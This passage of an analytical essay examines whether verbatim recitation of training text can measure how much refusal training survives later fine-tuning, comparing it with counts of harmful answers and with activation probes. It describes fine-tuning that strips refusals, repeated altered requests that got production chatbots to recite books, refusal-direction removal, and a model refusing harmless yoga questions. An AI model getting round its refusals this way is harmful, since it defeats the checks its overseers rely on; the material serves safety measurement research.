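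The email experiment doesn't quite fit the proposal either. Short questions with one-line answers are unlike most pretraining text, yet training on them improved recall. The facts were probably familiar to the model because they came from Wikipedia, so familiar content may matter more than familiar wording.

Practice at remembering may be a simpler explanation for all of these cases. A model can predict Woolf's next sentence or answer an obscure factual question partly from memory, so training on either gives it practice at using its memory. It can't remember a story that a machine has just made up. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by repeating the email experiment with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model has to work out. If address recall rose just as much, practice at remembering would not be the explanation.

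### Reading the rate when two things change

The extraction rate can be badly misleading when refusals and access to memory both change. Suppose an aligned model refuses 80 percent of requests for memorized passages and has access to 60 percent of those passages. It recites a passage whenever it has access and doesn't refuse. If refusals are unrelated to access, its extraction rate is 20 percent of 60 percent, or 12 percent.

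Now suppose later training produces two different models. One refuses as often as before but can access 90 percent of passages, which gives an extraction rate of 18 percent. The other refuses only one request in five, but its access has fallen to 20 percent of passages, a loss of two thirds like the one in the largest StarCoder2 model. Its extraction rate is 16 percent. A researcher going by the extraction rate alone would wrongly conclude that the first model refuses less often than the second.

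| | Access to memory raised | Access to memory lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal kept | The rate rises from 12% to 18% and wrongly suggests that refusal training has weakened. DeepSeek-V3.1 is close to this case for questions about email addresses. | The rate falls from 12% to 4%. It suggests that refusals are intact, which is true, but the fall comes from forgetting. |
| Refusal lost | The rate rises from 12% to 72%. It correctly suggests that refusals have weakened, but better access accounts for part of the rise. | The rate rises from 12% to 16%, so a large loss of refusals looks like a small one. With a little more forgetting, the rate wouldn't rise at all. |

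## How can the rate be turned into a measure of what survives?

To turn extraction rates into an estimate of how much safety training is left, one has to compare the drop between the base and aligned models with the later recovery. None of the studies described so far expresses the recovery as a share of the drop, but that is the simplest way to make the proposal exact. Call this share the recovery fraction, R:

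R = (later − aligned) / (base − aligned)

The three terms in R are extraction rates, and they must be measured with the same procedure on the same passages. If a base model recites 60 percent of a book, the aligned model 10 percent and the retrained model 35 percent, R is (35 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 50 percent. R is zero if retraining changes nothing, and 100 percent if the retrained model recites as much as the base model.

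If the proposal's assumptions hold, 1 − R is the share of safety training that survives. It directly measures only the share of the drop in recitation that survives, whatever caused that drop.

### Two readings of the same refusal training

The aligned Llama 2 models recited nothing in the test by Nasr and colleagues, so R is the rate after fine-tuning divided by the base model's rate. For the 70B model, R is 0.12/4.11, or 2.9 percent, after fine-tuning on documents from the Pile, and 1.44/4.11, or 35 percent, after fine-tuning on the same number of recited strings.

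| Model | R, Pile documents | R, recited strings | "Surviving" share, Pile documents | "Surviving" share, recited strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 43% | 91% | 57% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7% | 68% | 93% | 32% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 35% | 97% | 65% |

Both readings for the 70B model start from the same refusal training, yet one suggests that it is almost untouched and the other that a third of it has gone. Both could be right, because R describes a model together with a particular kind of later training, and some kinds may do more damage than others. But R can't separate such damage from practice at reciting. At a minimum, anyone who quotes R should name the data behind it.

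R also depends on how one counts memorized text. For the same outputs from the 13B model after training on recited strings, R is 68 percent if one counts all memorized tokens, 79 percent if one counts each memorized passage only once, and 42 percent if one counts the outputs that contain any memorized text.

R also depends on the number of tries. Suppose the chance of reciting a passage in one try is 10 percent for the base model, 0.1 percent for the aligned model and 1 percent for the retrained model. With one try each, R is 0.9/9.9, or about 9 percent. With a hundred tries each, the chances of at least one success are about 100, 9.5 and 63 percent, and R is about 60 percent. Neither value is more correct, so a claim like "half the safety training is gone" has meaning only if the number of tries is specified.

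### When R exceeds 100 percent

For GPT-3.5, whose base version isn't public, GPT-3.5-instruct can stand in. Its rate was 2.48 percent, against 0.08 percent for the aligned model. After fine-tuning on Pile documents, R is

(4.27 − 0.08) / (2.48 − 0.08) = 175 percent.

After fine-tuning on recited strings, it is 700 percent. The surviving shares would be minus 75 and minus 600 percent, but an amount of safety training can't be negative.

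The stand-in for the base model may be partly responsible. Its rate was also only 0.85 percent in another of the paper's tests, and using that test's rates for both reference models would raise the two values of R to about 510 and 2,030 percent. But a real base model wouldn't necessarily set an upper limit either, since fine-tuning can make a model better at the test.

The base model's score after the same later training is a better top for the scale. Suppose the retrained model in the first example had reached 60 percent, the same as the base model, making R 100 percent. If the same training raises the base model from 60 to 75 percent, the corrected figure is 50/65, or 77 percent, so 23 percent survives instead of nothing.

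Even the corrected figure counts whatever the aligned model gains from practice as a loss of safety training.

### One book from Llama 3.1 405B

Liu and colleagues could use a real base model for Llama 3.1 405B, and it covered 92.0 percent of the book it recalled best. The instruction-tuned version scored 10.5 to 24.5 percent before training on Murakami and 49.7 to 80.3 percent afterwards.

The base model recites its best book almost completely, so that book is probably among the easiest to recover. Suppose it also had the highest score after fine-tuning. If the instruction-tuned version had its lowest score on that book, R is (80.3 − 10.5)/(92.0 − 10.5), or 86 percent. If the instruction-tuned version had its highest score on it, R is 83 percent. The instruction-tuned score hardly matters here because the score after fine-tuning is so close to the base score. But if the book had the lowest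 score after fine-tuning instead, R could be as low as 37 percent.

Calculating R therefore requires all three scores for the same book. If a book went from 10.5 to 49.7 percent and the base model covered 92 percent of it, R is 48 percent. If the base model covered only 55 percent, R is 88 percent, because there was much less to recover.

Books with little to recover also make a simple average of R misleading. Suppose one book goes from 10 to 74 percent, with a base score of 90 percent, and another goes from 10 to 10.5 percent, with a base score of 15 percent. Their recovery fractions are 80 and 10 percent, which average 45 percent. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 64.5/85, or 76 percent, which is more sensible because the first book has almost all of the recoverable text.

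It also makes sense to leave out passages that the base model hardly ever recites, but researchers should choose the passages using one set of outputs and score them on another. Suppose the base model has a 10 percent chance of reciting each passage, and researchers keep only those it recited in a single try. Its score on that try is 100 percent by construction, but on a fresh try it would be about 10 percent. Using the first figure would make the base score far too high and R far too low.

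### Why multiples mislead

Both experiments also report how many times more the models recite after later training. These multiples are easy to understand but unreliable when the aligned model recites almost nothing.

Nasr and colleagues give two figures for how much the rate increased when GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on recited strings, 210 times and over 900 times, apparently because they divide by two different aligned rates, 0.08 and 0.02 percent. The second rate is rounded, and rounding alone means the multiple based on it could be anywhere from about 670 to 1,120. Llama 2's aligned rate was zero, so no multiple can be calculated for it.

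This problem barely affects R. Lowering the aligned rate from 0.08 to 0.02 percent reduces R for GPT-3.5 from 700 to 685 percent. The value is still absurd, but that is due to the reference point at the top of the scale.

Multiples can also rank books in the wrong order. GPT-4o's coverage of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint* rose fivefold, from 4.0 to 20.1 percent. Its coverage of Cheryl Strayed's *Wild* tripled, from 15.3 to 46.4 percent, a rise almost twice as large in percentage points. *Portnoy's Complaint* has the higher multiple because it started lower, and a starting score that low may consist mostly of chance matches.

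### A chance floor that moves

The chance floor cancels out of R if it is the same for the base, aligned and retrained models. If chance and memory again overlap at random, a floor *f* and a remembered share *m* give a score of *f* + (1 − *f*)*m*. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the first *f*, and dividing one difference by the other removes the factor (1 − *f*).

The aligned and fine-tuned models probably have different floors. Aligned GPT-4o scored 7.36 percent on average, below the floor of 11.10 percent that Liu and colleagues found for fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model that recalled nothing could therefore score 3.74 percentage points higher than the aligned one.

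This problem is worst for books that the base model recites little of. If the base model covers 50 percent of a book, those 3.74 points produce an R of 9 percent. If it covers only 20 percent, they produce an R of 30 percent, although no memorized text has come back.

Measuring the floor separately for all three models and removing it from each score before calculating R would correct this. Counting only long runs would also help, but it makes the results less stable. When Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with other training authors, the three measures based on long runs changed by 15 to 21 percent on average, compared with 3 percent for coverage. It may be best to calculate R both ways and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one.

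### A curve instead of one number

Refusal training is shallow if a little later training is enough to undo it. A single value of R, measured at the end of a long fine-tuning run, can't show how little would have been enough. Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem.

| Later training examples | R for model A | R for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 60% | 60% |

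Model A lost half of its suppression of recitation after 100 examples of later training, while model B needed more than 1,000. Measuring R only at the end hides this difference, because the two models look the same by then. If R measures safety training at all, model A's safety training was much shallower. Plotting R against the amount of later training would show the difference, and the amount needed to reach an R of 50 percent would be a useful summary.

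Most of the measurements should come early in training. Qi and colleagues found that six weight updates removed most of a small model's refusals, so a curve that starts at 1,000 examples could miss the entire change. Recitation may also return quickly. Murakami's books provided 5,736 training excerpts, more than any other author's in the same-author experiments, yet training on other authors restored about as much text. If some of those authors' collections were much smaller, as seems likely, most of the recovery happened well before the end of the Murakami training. Testing the same books at several points in one run would show how quickly recitation returns.

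The number of examples is an imperfect measure of the amount of training. The two fine-tuning sets for Llama 2 each had 1,000 examples but gave very different values of R. A fair comparison between two aligned models would use the same examples in the same order, with a separate curve for each of several kinds of data, such as public-domain novels, ordinary instructions and computer code.

The curve might also turn downwards if an aligned model forgets as much during fine-tuning as the code models that Salerno and colleagues tested. R can then fall, even below zero, while the model's refusals continue to weaken.

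Putting the base model through the same training also helps here. Suppose the base model falls from 60 to 20 percent while the aligned model rises from 10 to 15 percent. The original formula gives an R of 10 percent (5/50), but using the base model's new score as the top of the scale gives 50 percent (5/10). Researchers should therefore publish the two curves together, so that readers can see whether the gap closed because the aligned model recited more or because the base model recited less.

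### How much uncertainty to report

Small samples make R less precise than it looks. After fine-tuning on Pile documents, Llama 2 70B recited memorized text in about 4 outputs out of 1,000, compared with about 96 for the base model. Calculated from these counts, R is about 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 11 percent. Fine-tuning on the recited strings instead produced 37 such outputs, which gives an R of 38 percent, with an interval of about 27 to 56 percent.

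These intervals are approximate, and they treat the aligned model's rate as exactly zero, which 1,000 outputs can't establish. Even so, the difference between the two fine-tuning sets is much too large to be due to chance.

The usual mistake with books is to treat every excerpt as independent evidence, when excerpts from a famous book tend to score high together. Liu and colleagues calculated some correlations from 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model and got very narrow intervals, but those combinations come from only 81 books and three models, so the real uncertainty is larger. For R, it would be better to draw whole books at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate R, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval that reflects the choice of books.

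The choice of prompt adds more uncertainty, since a model may recite a passage when given one summary but not another. Researchers could write several summaries of each excerpt and report how much R varies between them.

They should also repeat the later training with the examples in a different order and, ideally, with different examples of the same kind. More outputs from one retrained model can't show whether another run would have produced a similar model. The cost needn't be prohibitive. Nasr and colleagues paid $3 for their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 and $30 for those on GPT-4, although larger training sets and a hundred outputs per excerpt cost far more.

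Because R is a ratio, its uncertainty grows very quickly when the gap between the base and aligned models is small. If the interval for that gap includes zero, there is no measurable loss of recitation to recover, and R shouldn't be reported.

### Without a base model

The base model is often unavailable, as with GPT-4o, but one can still set a lower limit on R because no model can cover more than 100 percent of a book. GPT-4o's coverage of *Coraline* rose from 7.9 to 91.9 percent, so R is at least 84/92.1, or 91 percent, provided the base model recited at least as much as the fine-tuned one. Allowing for a chance floor of 11 percent after fine-tuning would lower this limit by only about one percentage point. For *Human Acts*, which rose from 6.3 to 25.4 percent, the same calculation gives a limit of only 20 percent, and the chance floor would cut that roughly in half. The method is therefore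 informative only for books that the fine-tuned model recites almost completely.

Another open model's base score is a poor substitute. Coverage of *Coraline* ranged from 63 to 92 percent among the three models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, so using another model's score could introduce an error of nearly 30 percentage points.

The top of the scale could also be the highest score that any later training has produced. Fine-tuning on Pile documents raised GPT-4's rate in the random-snippet test from 0.60 to 4.80 percent, and training on the recited strings raised it to 11.35 percent, so the Pile documents produced 39 percent of the largest known increase. This is a fair way to compare two training sets on one model, but it doesn't measure how much safety training survives, because the top of the scale moves whenever someone finds a more effective training set.

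In most cases, outsiders should report the aligned score, the later score and the difference between them, and leave out R. The developer has the base model and could run the same test on it. If the developer published that score for an agreed list of books, others could calculate R without the model having to be released.

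## How does the measure compare with counting answers to harmful requests?

Counting a model's answers to harmful requests tests its refusals more directly than recitation does. Researchers can use human judges, a list of phrases or another language model to decide which answers count as harmful. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is called the attack success rate, even when nobody disguises the requests. Researchers run the test before and after further training to see how much of the refusal training survives.

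### How quickly later training removes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of harmful fine-tuning examples could undo a chat model's safety training, and that even harmless data can weaken refusals. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work, including an experiment in which 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets were enough to make a model less safe.

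Newer models don't seem to withstand harmful fine-tuning much better. For *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a recent model from Alibaba, on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples. Llama then responded unsafely to 82–90 percent of harmful requests, and Qwen to 95–98 percent. The sets came from different sources, so they don't isolate the effect of size. But 100 examples did almost as much damage as 1,000, which is another reason to measure early in training.

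Many companies that fine-tune a chat model have no harmful examples in their data, so the effect of harmless data may matter more in practice. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta chat model, and four models derived from it. The researchers made these four by removing the original model's refusals and then training it to be safe again with a different method, which uses classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They fine-tuned all five models on 400 conversations and sent them 40 harmful requests.

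They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. For any other response, the judge rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the published formula for the score:

(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

A fairly specific answer (4) that is only moderately convincing (3) therefore scores 5/8, or 0.625.

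| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmless conversations only | After 20% harmful conversations | After 100% harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| One of the probe-trained models | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The probe-trained model and Llama 3 8B Instruct looked equally safe before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations then removed nearly all of the probe-trained model's safety but barely affected Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals. The other three probe-trained models also lost their safety. The researchers suggest that their method makes only a small update to the weights, which further training easily overrides, but they didn't test this explanation.

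A low attack success rate therefore shows that a model is safe now, but not how shallow its safety training is. How shallow it appears also depends on the data used in later training. After training on harmless conversations, Llama 3 8B Instruct's safety training appeared much more durable than the probe-trained model's, but when a fifth of the conversations were harmful, Llama did worse. The recovery fraction also depends on the later training data, so counting answers to harmful requests instead of measuring recitation doesn't remove the need to specify that training.

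A low score doesn't always mean that the model refuses, either. The main probe-trained models explicitly refused in at most 1 percent of their responses. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of them gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. Many other responses were garbled. These models were safe in the test, but they had almost no refusal behavior for later training to undo.

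### What counts as a harmful answer

The crudest way to count harmful answers is to search each response for a list of refusal phrases. A response that contains none of them counts as a successful attack, even if it is about fajitas and doesn't answer the request.

Nguyen and colleagues compared such a phrase list with a trained classifier and with a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. They tested eight kinds of attack on three small chat models, using 50 harmful requests. When they translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, the attack success rate was 96.0 percent with the phrase list, 62.7 percent with the classifier and 2.7 percent with the language model. The researchers read 50 of these responses from one model, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

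The classifier didn't always count more successes than the language model. For an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, the success rate was zero according to the classifier and 37.3 percent according to the language model. The researchers didn't have human labels for all the responses, so they couldn't calculate each judge's error rate.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the automated StrongREJECT judge agreed with human labels 89.5 percent of the time on one dataset. Human raters sometimes disagree with each other, too. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), their reliability was 0.88 for the overall verdict that a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 for whether it legitimized harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled harm.

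An error rate of 10 percent may sound tolerable, but it can distort comparisons badly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how. Let *a* be the true share of requests that get a harmful answer, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. On average, the measured rate is

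*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose two models both give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time for each. For the first model, the judge flags 76 percent of the harmful answers and 16 percent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46 percent. For the second, it flags 90 percent of the harmful answers and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

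The same thing can happen to one model before and after further training, because training changes how it writes. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well attacks worked, partly because attacks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. If fine-tuning also makes a model's answers vaguer or less accurate, a poor judge could count many useless answers as harmful.

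The judge's false positives resemble the chance floor in a recall test, and they can also change with later training. If *t* and *f* are known for each version of the model, one can correct the measured rate by subtracting *f* and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. But to estimate *t* and *f*, people have to label a sample of responses from every version. For recitation, a program can estimate the floor by running the same procedure on unseen books.

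Even within one project, a change of judge can affect the score. The paper on probe training reports scores of 0.22, 0.38 and 0.26 for one of its models on the same 40 requests, the last from a newer version of the judge. Readers could easily mistake a difference of that size between two models for a difference in safety.

### Which requests, and how many tries

Some supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests from a large earlier study, which covered 16 categories of forbidden use. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. They judged that complying with only one of the ten requests about politics would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

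Harmless requests in a test raise the share of requests that a model answers before any later training, which leaves less room for that share to rise. Suppose half of the requests are harmless. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers the rest scores 50 percent, and a model that has lost all its refusals scores 100 percent. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the first model was already half unsafe.

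The number of tries matters as much here as it does for recitation. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 50 requests without disguising them. With one try each, none succeeded according to any of the three judges. With 100 tries each, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100 percent according to the phrase list, 80 percent according to the classifier and 50 percent according to the language model. The researchers' informal reading put it at about 42 percent. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 0.7 percent chance per try would produce a rate of 50 percent.

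A rate based on 100 tries would therefore have started at 50 percent before any later training, and could at most have doubled. A rate based on one try would have started at zero. A company could make its refusal training look strong or weak by choosing the number of tries. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) make a similar complaint about attack settings in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, and want researchers to report how results vary across settings, not just the result from the best one.

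### The two measures side by side

| | Answers to harmful requests | Recited text |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring error | Judges can disagree enormously about the same responses | Scoring is mechanical, but short matches can arise by chance or from the prompt |
| Reference point | No natural upper end, though a version without refusals can serve | The base model, if it is available |
| Sensitivity | Often only 40 to 330 requests, and the rate soon nears its maximum | Tens of thousands of words per book, but many causes can move the score |
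| Cost | Low for one try per request, higher with repeated tries or human labels | About $11,500 for GPT-4o's outputs on 81 books |
| Risk in running the test | Produces harmful instructions | Produces copyrighted or private text |
| Closeness to the harm of concern | Tests the behaviour directly | Relies on a link between recitation and refusal |

Researchers can score recitation more reliably than answers to harmful requests if they count only long matches. A program that searches for 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* can't count a summary by mistake, but a judge of harmful answers can mistake a reply about fajitas for one about explosives.

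It is less clear that the recall test is more sensitive. If 4 out of 40 requests get a harmful answer, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is roughly 4 to 23 percent. With 330 requests and the same rate, it is about 7 to 14 percent, so a test of that size could easily miss a small loss of refusals. A recall test can be more precise because it scores far more words, but the added precision is of little use if it isn't clear what has changed.

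A scale for harmful answers also needs a reference point. One option is a version of the chat model with its refusals removed. In the probe experiment, that version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.76, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.11. On a scale between those two scores, similar to the recovery fraction, harmless fine-tuning moved the original model only about 2 percent of the way up, to 0.12. Fine-tuning on the mixture with 20 percent harmful conversations moved it 115 percent of the way.

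A change of judge version may explain part of the excess over 100 percent. But harmful examples can also teach a model to answer more fully, not just remove its refusals. Recitation scores rose above their reference point for a similar reason when GPT-3.5 was trained on strings it had memorized. With either measure, it is hard to separate the loss of safety training from practice at the test.

Both tests can produce text that researchers shouldn't publish. Harmful instructions are usually the more serious problem, and the people who check them have to read unpleasant material. A recall test can avoid most of the legal risk by using books in the public domain. A laboratory that isn't equipped to handle dangerous material may therefore prefer the recall test.

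Counting harmful answers measures the harm of concern more directly than recitation does, which seems more important than any of recitation's advantages. Better judges, larger sets of requests and more human labels can improve the count, but better scoring can't make recitation a measure of refusals if the two don't change together.

### Refusals and recitation in four chat products

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recorded both how hard it was to get past a model's refusals and how much text the model then recited. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, four chat models available in summer 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it wouldn't, they sent automatically altered versions of the request until one worked or they had tried 10,000. Once a model complied,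 they kept asking it for more of the book.

Their score is the share of the book that the model reproduced almost exactly, in order and in passages of at least 100 words, which is much stricter than book coverage with a five-word minimum. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training, and none of the four models could continue even its opening. Chance matches are therefore a much smaller concern than in the experiments with plot summaries.

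Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, so the table gives the number of attempts only for the other two models.

| Book | Attempts, Claude | Attempts, GPT-4.1 | Recited by Claude | Recited by GPT-4.1 | Recited by Gemini | Recited by Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter novel | 258 | 5,179 | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| *1984* | 6 | 183 | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
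| *Frankenstein* | 43 | 24 | 94.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 24 | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 23 | 9,949 | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 42 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Claude initially refused, but it recited more than either Gemini or Grok on all twelve books with reported results. If recitation mainly reflected refusals, Gemini and Grok should have recited the most. GPT-4.1 fits the expected pattern better, since it usually took the most attempts and recited little.

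The number of attempts doesn't predict how much a single model recites, either. Claude needed six attempts each for *1984* and *Beloved*, but it recited nearly all of *1984* and almost none of *Beloved*. It had most likely memorized *1984* far more thoroughly.

The number of attempts depends on how well the model memorized the book's opening as well as on its refusals. An attempt succeeded only if the response reproduced, in one unbroken run, at least 60 percent of the next words in the opening. A model that didn't refuse but had memorized the opening poorly would therefore also need many attempts, or fail altogether.

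Refusals limited how much text GPT-4.1 recited. It typically refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers got more text when they started again at each chapter and repeated requests that it had refused. The same request sometimes succeeded after a delay, so a refusal in the middle of a book didn't show that the model had memorized no more of it.

Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models. They chose different settings for each one to get as much text as possible, and mostly report a single run per book. They also say that altered requests might have changed the results for Gemini and Grok, which never received any. Even with these caveats, raw recitation is a poor way to compare refusal training across products, because a model's memory of a particular book can easily affect how much it recites more than any difference in refusals does.

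The study doesn't test the more careful version of the proposal, which compares a model with itself before and after later training and so at least holds the original training data constant. The refusals in this study also concerned requests to recite books, not harmful requests.

### Where the evidence doesn't overlap

The most useful experiment would measure both recitation and answers to harmful requests before and after the same later training. None of the fine-tuning experiments described so far did this. Zhang and Mireshghallah came closest, but they tested refusals only on questions about email addresses.

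| Later training | Change in recall | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Murakami's novels, GPT-4o | Coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 72.3% | Not tested |
| Machine-written stories, GPT-4o | Coverage of the same book rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, with no longer runs | Not tested |
| Factual questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Recall of email addresses rose from 0.155 to 0.370 | Not tested, but refusals of address questions didn't change |
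| Harmless conversations, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Not tested | Average score went from 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same with 20% harmful conversations, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Not tested | Average score rose from 0.11 to 0.86 |

Where one score is missing, it shouldn't be inferred from the other, because the two may not move together. Training a model on harmful conversations, which look nothing like novels, might remove its refusals without restoring its verbatim recall of novels.

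Measuring both scores at several points in one training run wouldn't be enough to test the proposal, because two scores that both rise during training will be correlated even if they have different causes. Researchers would need to compare several kinds of training data, including some that should affect one score much more than the other. If recitation still predicted the number of harmful answers across all these kinds of data, that would be good evidence for the proposal.

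Anyone who has already run a recall test could get a partial answer with little extra computation by sending the same fine-tuned models a few hundred harmful requests. The recall test itself requires generating a hundred outputs for every excerpt of 81 books.

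## How does the measure compare with readings taken inside the model?

Recited training text and answers to harmful requests are both outputs, and a model can produce the same output through different computations. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine those computations. They can look for an internal signal that a request is harmful or that a refusal is coming, or compare the probabilities that the base and aligned models assign to each word of a reply.

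### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before each reply began. At a given layer and token, they averaged the activations for the harmful instructions (*μ*) and for the harmless ones (*ν*), and subtracted:

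*r* = *μ* − *ν*.

If activations consisted of only two numbers, a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 2) would make *r* (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the two kinds of instruction. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate like this, and the researchers kept the one that affected refusals most on a separate set of instructions.

They then tested whether the direction affects refusal by removing or adding it. Removing it from the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct cut refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 1 percent. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The same approach worked on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

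Refusal may depend on more than one direction. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing one direction still left refusals at 20 percent, down from 68. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions could control refusal. Developers may also be able to train several refusal directions into a model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three models trained this way. In each, four to six directions could each make the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests on their own. A reading that tracks only one direction could miss refusal training that survives in the others.

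A bigger problem with using the direction as a gauge is that Arditi and colleagues found the same signal in four base models, which don't refuse harmful requests. Harmful instructions moved these models' activations along the chat models' refusal direction too. Safety training seems to connect refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced. If so, finding the signal after later training doesn't show that the connection is still there.

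### What a probe's accuracy means

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Papers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC can be misleading because it doesn't depend on the threshold above which the probe flags a request. Suppose two harmful requests score 8 and 9, two harmless ones score 2 and 3, and the threshold is 5. If later training lowers every score by 6, the AUC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags any of the requests.

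Something like this happens in real models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained probes on aligned models and applied them unchanged after a little fine-tuning had damaged the models' safety. The probes' AUC mostly stayed high, but with the old threshold they classified at most 60 percent of requests correctly in 49 of 72 test conditions, which is probably not much better than guessing.

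| What separates harmful from harmless requests | AUC |
|---|---|
| The words alone, without a language model | 0.834–0.846 |
| Probes on three base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Probes on aligned versions of those models | 0.946–0.976 |
| Aligned-model probes, unchanged, after damaging fine-tuning | 0.750–0.995 |

Most of the probes' success does not come from refusal training. Counting words alone accounts for most of their score, and probing the base models accounts for nearly all the rest. A probe could still score above 0.9 on a model that had lost all its refusal training, so probes need the base model as a reference point just as much as recitation does. The base and aligned scores differ by only about 0.04, which makes a partial loss hard to measure.

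A high AUC also doesn't mean that the probe detects harm itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### When the signal stays and the refusals go

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it as one signal or two. They took readings at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds tokens after the instruction. When a model had accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. The earlier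 reading therefore tracks whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse.

The researchers also changed the model's activations. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", although the same push makes models refuse ordinary requests. This is good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. *HARC* (2026) also measured both directions. It found that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and reported a similar structure in five model families.

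When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed. They see this as an advantage, because a monitor that reads the signal would keep working after such an attack. But it also means the signal cannot measure refusal training, because it stays nearly the same when the refusals disappear.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can recover some of the content that instruction-tuned models decline to state, and that probes trained on the base model sometimes work too. Similarly, Llama 3.1 405B still had the books in its weights when it had mostly stopped reciting them. But Ulurmak and Kurban rightly call such accounts hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation of safety training.

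How far a direction turns during fine-tuning may be more informative than whether a probe can still read it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction turns during instruction fine-tuning, and that penalizing this movement reduced the loss of safety. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code-writing models, harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness directions by 54.4 degrees on average, compared with 20.4 degrees under a method designed to protect refusals.

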